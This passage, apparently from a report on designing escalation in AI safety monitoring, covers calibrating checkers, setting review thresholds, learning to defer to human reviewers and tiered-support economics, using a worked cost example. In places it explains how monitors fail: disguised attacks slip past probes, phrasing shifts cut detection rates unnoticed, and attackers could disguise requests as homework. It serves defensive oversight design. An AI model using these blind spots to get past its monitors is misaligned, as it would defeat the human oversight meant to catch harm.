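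People also disagreed with one another more often about the cases the system left undecided, with an average agreement of 0.815 on these and 0.902 on the rest. The system was therefore finding difficult cases, but a reviewer who receives them may find them difficult too.

### How well does confidence track accuracy?

Without such calibration, a language model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If checkers behave the same way, they will keep too many hard cases and escalate too many easy ones.

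More capable models help only to some extent. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the probabilities they gave. Scores generally improved with model size and longer reasoning, and two models beat the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a checker's thresholds will still be valid after an upgrade.

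Training may be part of the reason. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that tests which mark answers only right or wrong reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's, and that their confidence was much the same whether the answer was right or wrong. When asking a checker for a confidence score, it may be safer to present its verdict as somebody else's.

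Even so, a checker's confidence is usually of some help in predicting whether it is right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. After an audit, it attempted 87 of them. Its stated odds had an *AUROC* of 0.714, meaning that about 71% of the time, a conjecture it resolved had higher odds than one it failed to resolve, compared with 50% by chance.

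These studies mostly concern exam questions and mathematics. The closest evidence for monitoring comes from *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words. The researchers used it to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, including deception and power seeking, on 44 sets of test cases. It ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886, and cost far less than the language-model judges that usually score these tests.

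Jev's probabilities looked accurate when the researchers pooled all the test sets, but not within each set. Its average probability typically missed the true share of misbehaviour in a set by 12.5 percentage points, so a threshold that suited one set did not suit the next. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled cases helped overall, but made results slightly worse on the sets with the most trustworthy labels. Jev's confidence was still useful for routing. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of its decisions, median accuracy rose from 79.3% to 93.3%.

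Older checkers had similar trouble. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe prompts and answers. The best had an average calibration error of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. One model's error ranged from 9% on one set of prompts to 68% on another. Another classified jailbreak prompts very well but had a calibration error of 34.9% on them, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model's scores work as probabilities.

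In the running example, an error of even one percentage point would be five times the lower threshold of 0.002. Errors at that threshold also cost much more than errors at the upper one. If the company stops a case that it should have reviewed, it loses at most $30, which is the $50 cost of a wrongful stop minus the $20 saved by skipping the review. If the checker gives a score of 0.001 to a case whose true probability of harm is 0.05, the company saves $20 but takes on an expected loss of $500. Developers should therefore spend most of their calibration effort on the low scores.

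### Too few harmful cases to calibrate on

Low scores are also the hardest to calibrate. Suppose the company wants to check that two in a thousand cases with scores near 0.002 are harmful. Labelling 5,000 such cases would take all twenty of its reviewers more than five days, and they would expect to find about ten harmful ones. The true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.004.

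A limit on the overall error rate doesn't help when only one case in 10,000 is harmful. A checker that labeled every case harmless would be right 99.99% of the time, so it would meet a 1% error limit without escalating any cases or catching any harmful ones. The guarantee in Jung and colleagues' system is useful because people prefer each of two answers reasonably often. In monitoring, a random sample of 500 cases would have only about a 5% chance of containing a harmful one.

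*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) sets a separate error limit for each class. In monitoring, the developer would choose the largest share of harmful cases that the checker may let through and the largest share of harmless cases that it may stop, counting only the cases it decides. The method then searches for two thresholds that meet both limits with high probability and leave as few cases as possible undecided.

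The guarantee holds even if the score is inaccurate, though a poor score leaves more cases undecided. It also holds when the base rate changes, because each limit depends on only one class, harmful or harmless. A developer can therefore calibrate on equal numbers of each and then use the thresholds where harm is very rare.

With a small calibration sample, the method still leaves more cases undecided than necessary. In one simulation, Rava and Gang limited both error rates to 10% and calibrated on 500 cases of each class. The method left 42.2% of cases undecided, whereas someone who knew the true distributions could have left 19.4%. A rival method that relied on the observed error rates left fewer undecided, but it exceeded at least one limit in roughly half to three-quarters of runs, depending on how far apart the classes were. If the calibration data contain no cases of one class, Rava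 and Gang's method leaves every case undecided. That is justified, but the company would have to escalate 1,000,000 cases a day.

To show with 95% confidence that its checker misses no more than 5% of harmful cases, the company would need to test it on at least 59 of them, and the checker would have to catch all 59. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 590,000 reviews, or all of the reviewers' time for 615 days.

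In practice, developers write harmful examples themselves or pay people to attack their systems. Rava and Gang's result applies to these examples only if they resemble real ones, which is a large assumption when real attackers are trying to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues' probe caught far fewer disguised attacks than short, direct requests, so a threshold calibrated on the short requests would miss far more disguised attacks than the calibration indicated.

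Rarity can also distort the scores. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found in simulations that a standard classifier's calibration worsened and its probabilities became more exaggerated as one class became rarer in the training data.

### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the ones used for calibration. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure by calibrating on answers from some chat models and judging answers from others. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but at the 85% target it decided 55.4% of cases instead of 63.2%.

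Safety checkers have done worse under larger changes. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set one jailbreak detector's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of prompts from a tidy collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate was about 12% to 27%, depending on which language model the detector was monitoring. If the company's false-alarm rate of 1% rose in the same proportion, its checker would flag about 23,000 to 54,000 harmless cases a day.

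A stricter threshold may not solve this. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a checker for AI agents with a threshold so strict that it raised no false alarms on 192 calibration cases. On harmless requests with new wording and formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. The strict threshold also reduced how many of the first model's 19 harmful replies the checker caught, from 11 to 1. The samples are small, but they show that a developer can give up most of a checker's detection rate and still not get a low false-alarm rate.

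Often the score still separates good cases from bad, and only the threshold is wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for hidden triggers planted in language models, found this when it compared conversation, mathematics, programming and summarising. It recommends recalibrating the detector on traffic from each setting where it will run, instead of training a new one for each setting.

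Larger shifts can also damage the ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures and on tissue scans from a different hospital. As the images became less familiar, the classifiers no longer reliably abstained on the difficult ones, and they made confident mistakes. No threshold can fix that, so the paper advises adding a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) says that a guarantee against every shift requires either assumptions about the data or a system that can decline to act.

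The company can at least keep its false-alarm rate steady without labelling anything. Since 9,999 of every 10,000 cases are harmless, the share of traffic the checker flags (1.01%) is almost the same as its false-alarm rate (1%). If that share doubles overnight, the cause is almost certainly a change in harmless traffic, and the company can move the threshold. A fall in the detection rate is much harder to see. If attackers found a phrasing that cut it from 95% to 50%, the checker would flag 45 fewer cases a day out of 10,094, and chance alone moves that total by about 100.

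## How does the reviewer's own skill change what should be sent up?

The escalation band that Chow's rule gave the company, from 0.002 to 0.6, assumes that reviewers are never wrong. Real reviewers make mistakes, and more on some kinds of case than on others. Learning to defer takes this into account. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced it with the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model does badly on melanomas that lack pigment, so under selective prediction it would send them to a doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should make the decision, however unsure it is. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should hand over more cases than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

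### Comparing two chances of being right

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule. If every error costs the same and asking the reviewer is free, the system should defer when

P(reviewer is right about this case) ≥ P(checker is right about this case).

If asking the reviewer carries a penalty, the reviewer's chance of being right must exceed the monitor's by at least that penalty. Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer is equally reliable on every case.

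One study used records of criminal defendants to test a system that learns when to defer to a reviewer. The task was to predict who would reoffend. The simulated reviewer had information that the model lacked, but about 30% of its decisions on younger defendants were deliberately reversed, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system that learned to defer still did better than either the model or the reviewer alone. It deferred more often on older defendants, where the reviewer was reliable. At every rate of deferral, it was also more accurate than a system that ignored the reviewer's weaknesses. A pair of score thresholds can't adjust for those weaknesses, because it treats two cases with the same score alike even if the reviewer is good at one and bad at the other.

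### A reviewer who misses one harmful case in five

Suppose that the company's reviewers catch 80% of the harmful cases they see and never stop a harmless one. A review now costs $20 plus the expected loss from the harmful cases that the reviewer lets through. The three options cost

- pass: 10,000p
- stop: 50(1 − p)
- review: 20 + 0.2 × 10,000p = 20 + 2,000p.

Reviewing has a lower expected loss than passing when 20 + 2,000p < 10,000p, so p must be above 0.0025. It has a lower expected loss than stopping when 20 + 2,000p < 50 − 50p, so p must be below about 0.015. The range of p where reviewing is best, which ran from 0.002 to 0.6, now runs from 0.0025 to about 0.015.

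Nearly all of the change is at the high end of the probability range. At p = 0.1, stopping the case costs $45, but reviewing it costs $220, of which $200 is the expected loss from the reviewer clearing a harmful case. When one of these reviewers clears a case, the odds that it is harmful fall to a fifth. A case that started at 0.1 is still at about 0.022, more than four times the level at which the company should stop it. Above a starting probability of about 0.024, the company should stop the case even if a reviewer clears it, so it gains nothing by paying $20 for the review.

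The upper threshold is very sensitive to the reviewer's first few mistakes:

| Harmful cases the reviewer catches | Escalation band | Largest gain from one review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0020 to 0.60 | $29.75 |
| 99% | 0.0020 to 0.20 | $29.25 |
| 95% | 0.0021 to 0.055 | $27.26 |
| 90% | 0.0022 to 0.029 | $24.78 |
| 80% | 0.0025 to 0.015 | $19.80 |
| 60% | 0.0033 to 0.0074 | $9.85 |
| 40% | none | none |

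A reviewer who catches fewer than about 40% of harmful cases isn't worth consulting at this price. If reviewers who catch 80% of them also stopped a tenth of harmless cases, the band would narrow slightly further, to between 0.0031 and 0.012.

If the company knows only that the cheap checker flagged a case, the case's probability is 0.0094, still inside the band. Reviewing it instead of stopping it saves about $11, compared with $30 if reviewers were perfect.

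Keeping the most suspicious cases away from people depends on stopping being cheap. If stopping meant a $5,000 shutdown, the same 80% reviewers would be worth consulting up to a probability of about 0.71. The result also depends on reviewers missing the same share of harmful cases at every score. Blatant cases tend to score high and are probably easier for people to catch too. If so, the true upper threshold is higher than 0.015.

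The example also shows why the rule has to compare expected losses, rather than accuracy, when some errors are worse than others. At p = 0.1, the reviewer is right 98% of the time and stopping the case is right only 10% of the time, yet stopping has the lower expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by assigning each kind of error its own loss.

### Training the checker and the deferral rule together

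The company could build a deferral rule by separately training the checker and a second model that predicts when the reviewer is right. It would then send up the cases where the reviewer is more likely to be right than the checker. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this gives the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag use a simple example to show how it can fail otherwise. The cases fall into two groups. Each case has one of two labels, and the checker can only separate the labels with a straight line. The reviewer is always right about the larger group, whose labels no straight line can separate. A checker trained on all the cases fits neither group. If the company trains the checker together with the deferral rule, the checker can leave the larger group to the reviewer and use the line that suits the smaller one.

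Training them together requires a loss function, a number that measures how badly the system is doing and that training tries to reduce. Developers minimize a smooth substitute for the number of wrong final decisions, known as a *surrogate loss*. They don't minimize the number of wrong decisions directly because a tiny adjustment to the model usually leaves that number unchanged, which gives training no direction. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it would lead to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

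Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside "harmful" and "harmless". The model gives each answer a score q, and the three scores add up to one. For a training case whose true label is y, the loss is

−log q(y) − [reviewer was right] × log q(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the reviewer judged the case correctly and 0 if not. The loss therefore rewards a high score for the true label and, when the reviewer was right, a high score for deferring. If a is the reviewer's chance of being right, the best possible score for deferring is a/(1 + a), and the best score for each label is its true probability divided by 1 + a. Suppose a case has a 70% chance of being harmless and the reviewer has an 80% chance of judging it correctly. The scores are then 0.39 for harmless, 0.17 for harmful and 0.44 for deferring, so the system defers. Dividing everything by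 the same number leaves the order unchanged, which is why the surrogate is consistent.

Consistency doesn't guarantee a good result when the checker is too simple to express the optimal rule, like the one that can only draw straight lines. Theorists have since worked on a second property, *realizable consistency*, which means that minimizing the loss finds a checker and deferral rule that make no errors whenever the limited family contains such a pair. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) provides losses with both properties for systems with several experts. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) calls that analysis the most general so far.

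In experiments, joint training helped most when the checker was simple or had little data. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 versions of the straight-line problem, and joint training beat the two-step method by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when the loss ignored the true label of every training case the reviewer had judged correctly. Otherwise the two methods tied. They also tested both methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and the two-step method 62.3%. With all the training data, and averaged over experts who knew different numbers of classes, the advantage shrank to about one point. On tweets labelled for hate speech, joint training scored 92.9% and the two-step method 92.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

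Combining a classifier with a reviewer can also make unfair treatment worse. On the tweets, the classifier alone wrongly flagged African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. The simulated reviewer's gap was only 3 points, but when the two-step method combined them, the gap grew to 44.9 points. A company that tests its classifier and its reviewers separately could miss this problem.

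For most monitoring systems, it seems safer to train the checker to judge every case as well as it can and to learn the deferral rule afterwards. Joint training may suit a probe, which is simple and has few real attacks to learn from, but the company's reviewers can take fewer than one case in a thousand, which leaves the checker little room to specialize. A specialized checker would also be weak on the cases it had learned to hand over, and overloaded reviewers couldn't take them.

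### When is the checker's confidence enough?

Developers often have to build a cascade from models that somebody else has already trained. The simplest rule is then to escalate whenever the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is as good as the optimal rule, which is to escalate when

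P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c,

where c is the cost of running the second model. Confidence measures only the first model's chance of being right. That is enough if the cases on which the first model is least confident are also the ones on which the second would improve most. This is true, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on everything.

Sending up the cases that the first model is least confident about works less well if the second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small general image classifier with a larger one that they had trained on every dog picture in a collection but on only a few of the other pictures. The rule based on the small model's confidence sent the larger model difficult pictures of all kinds, including many that the small model was better at classifying. A rule that used both models' confidence sent it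 mostly dogs and was more accurate. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, the two rules did about equally well. A monitoring system would waste reviews in the same way if a probe sent every borderline case to a second checker that was good only at recognizing cyberattacks.

Confidence also fails as a guide to what to escalate when some labels are close to random. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 classes. The first model was rightly unsure about those classes, but the second was no more accurate on them, so escalating them achieved nothing. Vague content rules can have a similar effect. If two careful reviewers would disagree about whether a request breaks a rule, a more expensive checker can't settle it, and somebody needs to rewrite the rule.

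The third difficulty they tested was a change in the mix of cases. They trained both models on data in which some classes were rare and tested them on data in which all classes were equally common. The larger model did better on the classes that had been rare in training, but the smaller model's confidence was a poor guide to which cases belonged to those classes.

In all three situations, Jitkrittum and colleagues got better results from a small additional network. They trained it on labelled cases to predict, from the first model's output alone, how much the second model would improve on the first. It adds very little computation because it doesn't run the second model. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) describes a similar rule that combines estimates of the current model's confidence and the next model's.

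Such a network can learn only from the first model's output. If the second model's mistakes look random given that output, the learned rule becomes the confidence rule again. The network can also overfit. In one of the dog experiments, a network with just two small hidden layers did well on its training data and poorly on new pictures. Most monitoring teams have few harmful examples, so overfitting is a serious risk, and the confidence rule is a sensible default unless the next tier is clearly a specialist.

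The confidence rule has worked reasonably well in at least one realistic test with people as the second tier. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI system that used web searches to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They ran it fifty times on each sentence and took the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When that share was 62% or less, they replaced the system's verdict with the majority verdict of several paid online raters.

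| | AI alone | Raters alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| The 280 low-confidence sentences | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

The raters also found the low-confidence sentences difficult, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's, so routing by confidence helped. It produced about thirty more correct verdicts, though this gain may be slightly overstated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. When they raised the threshold above about 74%, the combination of raters and AI no longer beat the AI alone, because the raters were overruling the AI on sentences that it judged better than they did.

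### Several reviewers with different skills

When several reviewers are available, the optimal rule is to send the case to the reviewer most likely to be right about it, provided she is more likely to be right than the checker. Adding a reviewer can never make this rule perform worse, because the system doesn't have to send her any cases. In practice, though, adding reviewers can make training worse, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt*.

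The usual surrogate loss adds a term for every reviewer who was right about a training case. The best possible scores are then the true probabilities divided by one plus the sum of all the reviewers' chances of being right. In the earlier example, the scores for harmless and harmful were 0.39 and 0.17. With eight reviewers who are each 80% likely to be right, they fall to 0.095 and 0.041. The order is still correct, so the loss is still consistent, but the gap has shrunk from 0.22 to 0.05 and is harder to learn from limited data.

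Liu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew five breeds of dog especially well. When they increased the number of experts from 4 to 20, the system's error rate on a large set of pictures rose from 42.7% to 48.0%, even though the experts collectively knew more. On MiceBone, an image collection labelled by real annotators, going from two annotators to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7%. Their solution rewards only one reviewer for each training case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. With this change, the MiceBone error rate fell from 15.2% to 13.4% as they added annotators.

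Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that this solution pushes down the scores of all the other reviewers who were right. A reviewer with a small early lead stays ahead, and the system may never learn that someone else is better at a rare kind of case. They propose estimating each reviewer's chance of being right separately, so that raising one reviewer's score doesn't lower another's. Their method preserved the rare specialists in simulations, and on a set of clothing pictures it beat the usual surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons.

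Separate estimates seem better for monitoring. If only one of the company's twenty reviewers can recognize a dangerous virology question, the company needs a training method that accounts for her skill even though such questions are rare.

### Finding out what each reviewer is good at

All of these methods need each reviewer's decisions on cases with known answers. In the running example, these decisions accumulate slowly. If the reviewers draw their 960 cases at random from those flagged, each reviewer sees a harmful case about once every two days and needs more than six weeks to see twenty. If a reviewer catches sixteen of those twenty, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the upper threshold for sending her cases could be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.046.

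One remedy is to predict the missing decisions. Mozannar and Sontag had real people's labels for 5,000 images but not for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when a typical person would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for the two-step method and 95.2% for the people alone. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that as few as 20 labelled images per expert can be enough for useful predictions. But its simulated experts were always right about certain classes, which makes their skills much easier to learn than those of real reviewers.

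Reviewers' skills also change. In Jain and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of individual raters working without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, as the pool of raters gained practice. A deferral rule trained on the first round would have underestimated the raters' accuracy by the last.

A company could keep updating its rule as decisions come in, but the system would learn only from the cases it sends up. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for experts who can take only a limited number of cases. If an early version of the rule wrongly treats reviewers as bad at some kind of case, the system will stop sending them those cases and may never collect the evidence to correct the mistake. Sending up a few of these cases anyway would help prevent this.

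The problem is harder when the reviewers' verdicts are the only evidence of the true answers. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) study systems in which the people who handle deferred cases also supply the training labels. Suppose three-quarters of them judge one group of cases perfectly but can only guess at the other, and the remaining quarter have the opposite strengths. If the system starts by picking reviewers at random, it is right 87.5% of the time on the first group and 62.5% on the second. Keswani and colleagues proved that training on the reviewers' combined verdicts doesn't narrow this gap, because the training rewards reviewers who agree with the majority.

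Their solution is to start with some outside knowledge of reviewers' skills, such as which dialects a reviewer speaks or how she did on a few posts with known answers. They tested this on about 25,000 tweets with forty simulated reviewers, thirty of whom knew mainly standard English and ten mainly African-American English. Telling the system about two suitable reviewers for each dialect raised accuracy from 79%, the result for randomly chosen panels of five, to 82% or 83%, depending on the version of the method. Accuracy still differed between the dialects by 16 points or more.

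The same thing could happen in monitoring if most reviewers overlooked the same attack technique. Their decisions to clear those cases would enter the training data as correct answers. The checker would then be trained to pass such cases, and the deferral rule would be trained to treat reviewers as reliable on them. To prevent this error from reinforcing itself, the company needs some cases whose true answers don't depend on the reviewers, such as attacks it planted itself.

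## Where do the economic and machine-learning answers agree and differ?

Garicano's model, Chow's rule and learning to defer all rest on one comparison. Suppose that the company expects to lose A from mistakes if the lower tier decides a case itself, and B if the next tier decides it. The lower tier should escalate the case when

A − B > r,

in other words, when the expected loss avoided exceeds the review price.

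If reviewers never make mistakes, B is zero and the result is Chow's rule. If B varies from case to case, the result is the deferral rule.

Garicano's rule needs the stronger assumption that a worker always knows whether she can solve a problem. A is then zero for the problems she can solve and a full unit of output for the rest, so deciding what to escalate is easy. The hard decision comes earlier, when the firm weighs the cost of teaching her to solve a kind of problem against the cost of the escalations this would avoid.

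| | What the lower tier knows about its own mistakes | Mistakes by the upper tier | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano's rule | Which problems it can't solve | Can't solve problems it hasn't learned, and knows which | Training, staffing and who asks whom |
| Chow's rule | The chance that it is wrong | None | Thresholds |
| Deferral rule | An estimate of the chance that it is wrong | More on some kinds of case than on others | The deferral rule, and sometimes the checker |

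### Cheaper reviews and better checkers

All three approaches recommend more escalation when reviews become cheaper. If the review price fell from $20 to $10, the band would widen from 0.002–0.6 to 0.001–0.8 for perfect reviewers, and from 0.0025–0.015 to 0.0013–0.020 for reviewers who miss one harmful case in five. Garicano's workers escalated nearly twice as much when the communication cost halved.

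Improving the cheap checker usually reduces escalation. The company's checker can't distinguish among the 10,094 cases it flags, so if reviewers make no mistakes, the company should send them all of these cases. Suppose a better checker split the cases into a group of 1,000 that includes 90 of the harmful ones and a group of 9,094 that includes the other five. A case in the larger group would have a probability of about 0.0005 of being harmful, which is low enough to pass without review, so only the 1,000 would go to reviewers.

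But a better checker can also justify more reviews. The present one passes 989,906 cases, five of them harmful. If a new checker could pick out 1,000 of these that included four of the five harmful ones, each would have a 0.004 probability of being harmful. The company should then start reviewing them, because it would pay $20,000 a day to avoid $40,000 of harm. This can't happen in Garicano's model, where a worker who learns more asks for help less often, never more, because she didn't overlook any problems before.

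### A gatekeeper who can fail

The model in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) is closer to monitoring, because its lower tier can try a case and fail. A gatekeeper diagnoses a customer's problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. She is less likely to solve more complex problems, so she should refer those above some level of complexity and keep the rest. That level depends on the cost of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist. *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre* (Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky, 2005) counts three costs: staff, customers' waiting time, and "mistreatment", meaning a gatekeeper's failed attempts.

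A simple version of the threshold shows how these costs work. Let an attempt by the gatekeeper cost a, treatment by the specialist cost s, and a failed attempt add m before the customer reaches the specialist. If the gatekeeper succeeds with probability w, an attempt costs a + (1 − w)(s + m) on average, and an immediate referral costs s. She should try when

w > (a + m) / (s + m).

Suppose the company adds an automatic investigator between the cheap checker and the reviewers. The investigator costs $1 a case, a review costs $20, and a failed investigation adds $5 in delay costs. The investigator should try any case it has more than a 24% chance of settling.

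A threshold that low is safe only if somebody notices every failure. A bank customer who still can't log in will complain, but a monitor that clears a harmful case gets no complaint. If each unnoticed failure costs the company $10,000, the investigator needs a much better chance of success:

| Share of failures that somebody notices in time | Chance of success needed to justify an attempt |
|---|---|
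| 100% | 24% |
| 99% | 85% |
| 90% | 98.1% |
| 0% | 99.8% |

The last row nearly matches Chow's lower threshold, since a 99.8% chance of being right to pass a case means a 0.002 chance that the case is harmful. Most of the change comes from the first few unnoticed failures. Developers should therefore be cautious about borrowing referral rates from call centres or clinics, even if the diagrams look similar.

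The gatekeeper model applies well to visible failures in monitoring, such as when an investigator runs out of time, finds that a log is missing, or reaches no conclusion. The company can let the investigator try first and escalate the cases it can't finish. The model applies badly when the investigator is confident that a case is harmless.

Customer service chatbots are an extreme case of the economic answer, in a setting where failure is visible. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled a firm that can use human gatekeepers, a chatbot or both, after interviewing staff at BlackBeltHelp, which handles customer service for universities. A person has to weigh another attempt against the customers who are waiting, but a chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so it should try every fix it knows before it transfers anyone. In the formula above, a and m are close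 to zero, and so is the threshold.

Dada and colleagues also tested whether human agents need complicated transfer rules. They simulated millions of problems in which an agent could try three to six fixes in order. In more than 95% of them, no rule did better than a simple one in which the agent gives up after a set number of failures that depends on how busy the system is. The simple rule's average shortfall in profit was at most 0.006%. This is encouraging for simple thresholds, although the simulated agent knew each fix's chance of working and could see immediately when one failed.

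Automatic attempts can cost more than the chatbot's, which are close to free. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) used Jev, the commercial model that answers with probabilities, to clear plainly harmless requests before a language model reviewed the rest. Jev cleared about 34% of requests, which saved 23.9% before counting Jev's own cost. That cost was about a fifth of the cost of the language-model review, so the net saving was only 4.3%. At a stricter threshold, the two-tier system cost 4.7% more than the language model alone.

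This would matter much less if the reviewers were people. At the average price Li reports for Jev, screening 1,000,000 cases would cost about $32, little more than the cost of one and a half human reviews. But the invisible failures would matter just as much. In the first version of the analysis, Li found that the pre-screen caused no extra misses, but had chosen the threshold and measured the misses on the same requests. When Li chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the pre-screen added at least one miss in 47% of the random splits.

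### Rare cases and cases that reviewers judge well

In Garicano's model, workers send up rare problems. Under the deferral rule, the checker sends up the cases that reviewers would judge better than it would, by enough to justify using their time, and these cases may be common.

Suppose two kinds of case both score 0.005. Some are ordinary scams, and reviewers catch 95% of the harmful ones. Others hide malicious instructions in an obscure programming language, and reviewers catch only 20% of those. Stopping a case of either kind costs about $50. Counting the harm that reviewers miss, a review costs $22.50 for a scam and $60 for the obscure code, so the company should send scams to reviewers and stop the obscure code without a review. Garicano's model instead suggests that the lower tier should learn to handle scams, because they are common, and escalate the obscure code, because it is rare.

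His answer is right for the firm he describes because that firm has taught its helpers to handle the rare problems. The company has not trained its reviewers to read the obscure language. If it trained a few, sending the code up could become the better choice.

Garicano also treats every problem as worth the same, one unit of output, whereas monitored cases differ enormously in how much harm they could cause. A case with a 0.001 probability of being harmful isn't worth a $20 review if the possible harm is $10,000, because passing it costs only $10 on average. If the possible harm is $50,000, passing it costs $50 on average, so a $20 review by a perfect reviewer is well worth it, even though the case is no rarer and no harder to judge.

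Frequency is still a good guide to what the cheap checker should learn. BlackBeltHelp trains its chatbots on the most common enquiries first and adds unusual ones later, much as Garicano would advise. In monitoring, the common cases that use up reviewers' time are harmless. Suppose that 3,000 of the company's 9,999 daily false alarms come from students doing computer-security homework. If the company could review them all, teaching the checker to recognise homework would save $60,000 a day in reviews. But attackers might then start describing their requests as homework, so the company would need to test for that before relying on the new checker.

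### When is overlapping knowledge useful?

In Garicano's model, helpers gain nothing from knowing what the workers know, but in AI monitoring a second checker can be very useful even if it knows no more than the first.

Suppose the company runs a second checker on the 10,094 flagged cases. It has the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as the first, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 harmful cases and 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 47%, and the reviewers could easily read all 190 cases.

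The benefit comes entirely from the two checkers making different mistakes. If they made the same mistakes, the second would flag all 10,094 cases again, and the company would gain nothing by paying for it. This is the situation in Ide and Talamàs's model, where a firm never uses the same AI in both layers. Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes because they have *correlated errors*, meaning that both tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If the second checker repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 harmless cases would still go to reviewers, more than five times as many as they can read.

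Human reviewers also need much of the knowledge that Garicano would leave to the bottom tier. Because nearly all flagged cases are harmless, a reviewer spends most of the day recognising ordinary work that looks suspicious. Someone who had studied only cyberattacks would be slow at this and probably stop a lot of legitimate security research.

### Fixed reviewers or new ones

In Garicano's model, the firm chooses how many helpers to employ and what they know. Deferral methods normally treat the reviewers as fixed, and either treat the checker as fixed too or train it to take account of them. Both approaches are reasonable, but they apply to decisions on different timescales.

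The company's twenty reviewers can read 960 cases a day, so each day it has to choose which cases they read. Over a year, it can also change the number of reviewers. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful cases, reviewing a flagged case instead of stopping it saves about $11 after paying for the review. A new reviewer who reads 48 such cases a day would therefore save the company about $500 a day more than she costs. On these numbers, the company should hire enough reviewers to read all 10,094 cases flagged each day, which takes 211 people.

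The developer could also train its existing reviewers. Raising their detection rate from 80% to 90% would save about another $9.40 per review, or about $9,000 a day across all twenty. A developer who only adjusts the deferral rule will miss this saving. Where reviewers do badly, the rule sends them fewer cases, which is sensible for now but gives nobody a reason to improve their performance.

These choices affect one another. In Dada and colleagues' model, the firm chooses the number of human agents, the chatbot's training and the transfer policy together. When training was cheap, the firm trained the chatbot to resolve between 83% and 90% of requests, and at medium and high wages it employed no human gatekeepers. In some cases, though, the firm added a chatbot and kept all its staff, who gave better service because the chatbot had taken over some of the demand. A monitoring company that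 improves its cheap checker could likewise keep its twenty reviewers and give them more than ten minutes for each difficult case.

Hasija and colleagues compared a two-tier call centre with one staffed only by experts. When waiting was costly, the experts-only centre did better unless the gatekeepers in the first tier were highly skilled. The company can't send all its traffic straight to human reviewers, since 1,000,000 cases a day would need almost 21,000 of them. It could send them a small, urgent category, and the comparison suggests doing so when the automatic tiers are slow and settle few of those cases.

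### Will the lower tier escalate what it should?

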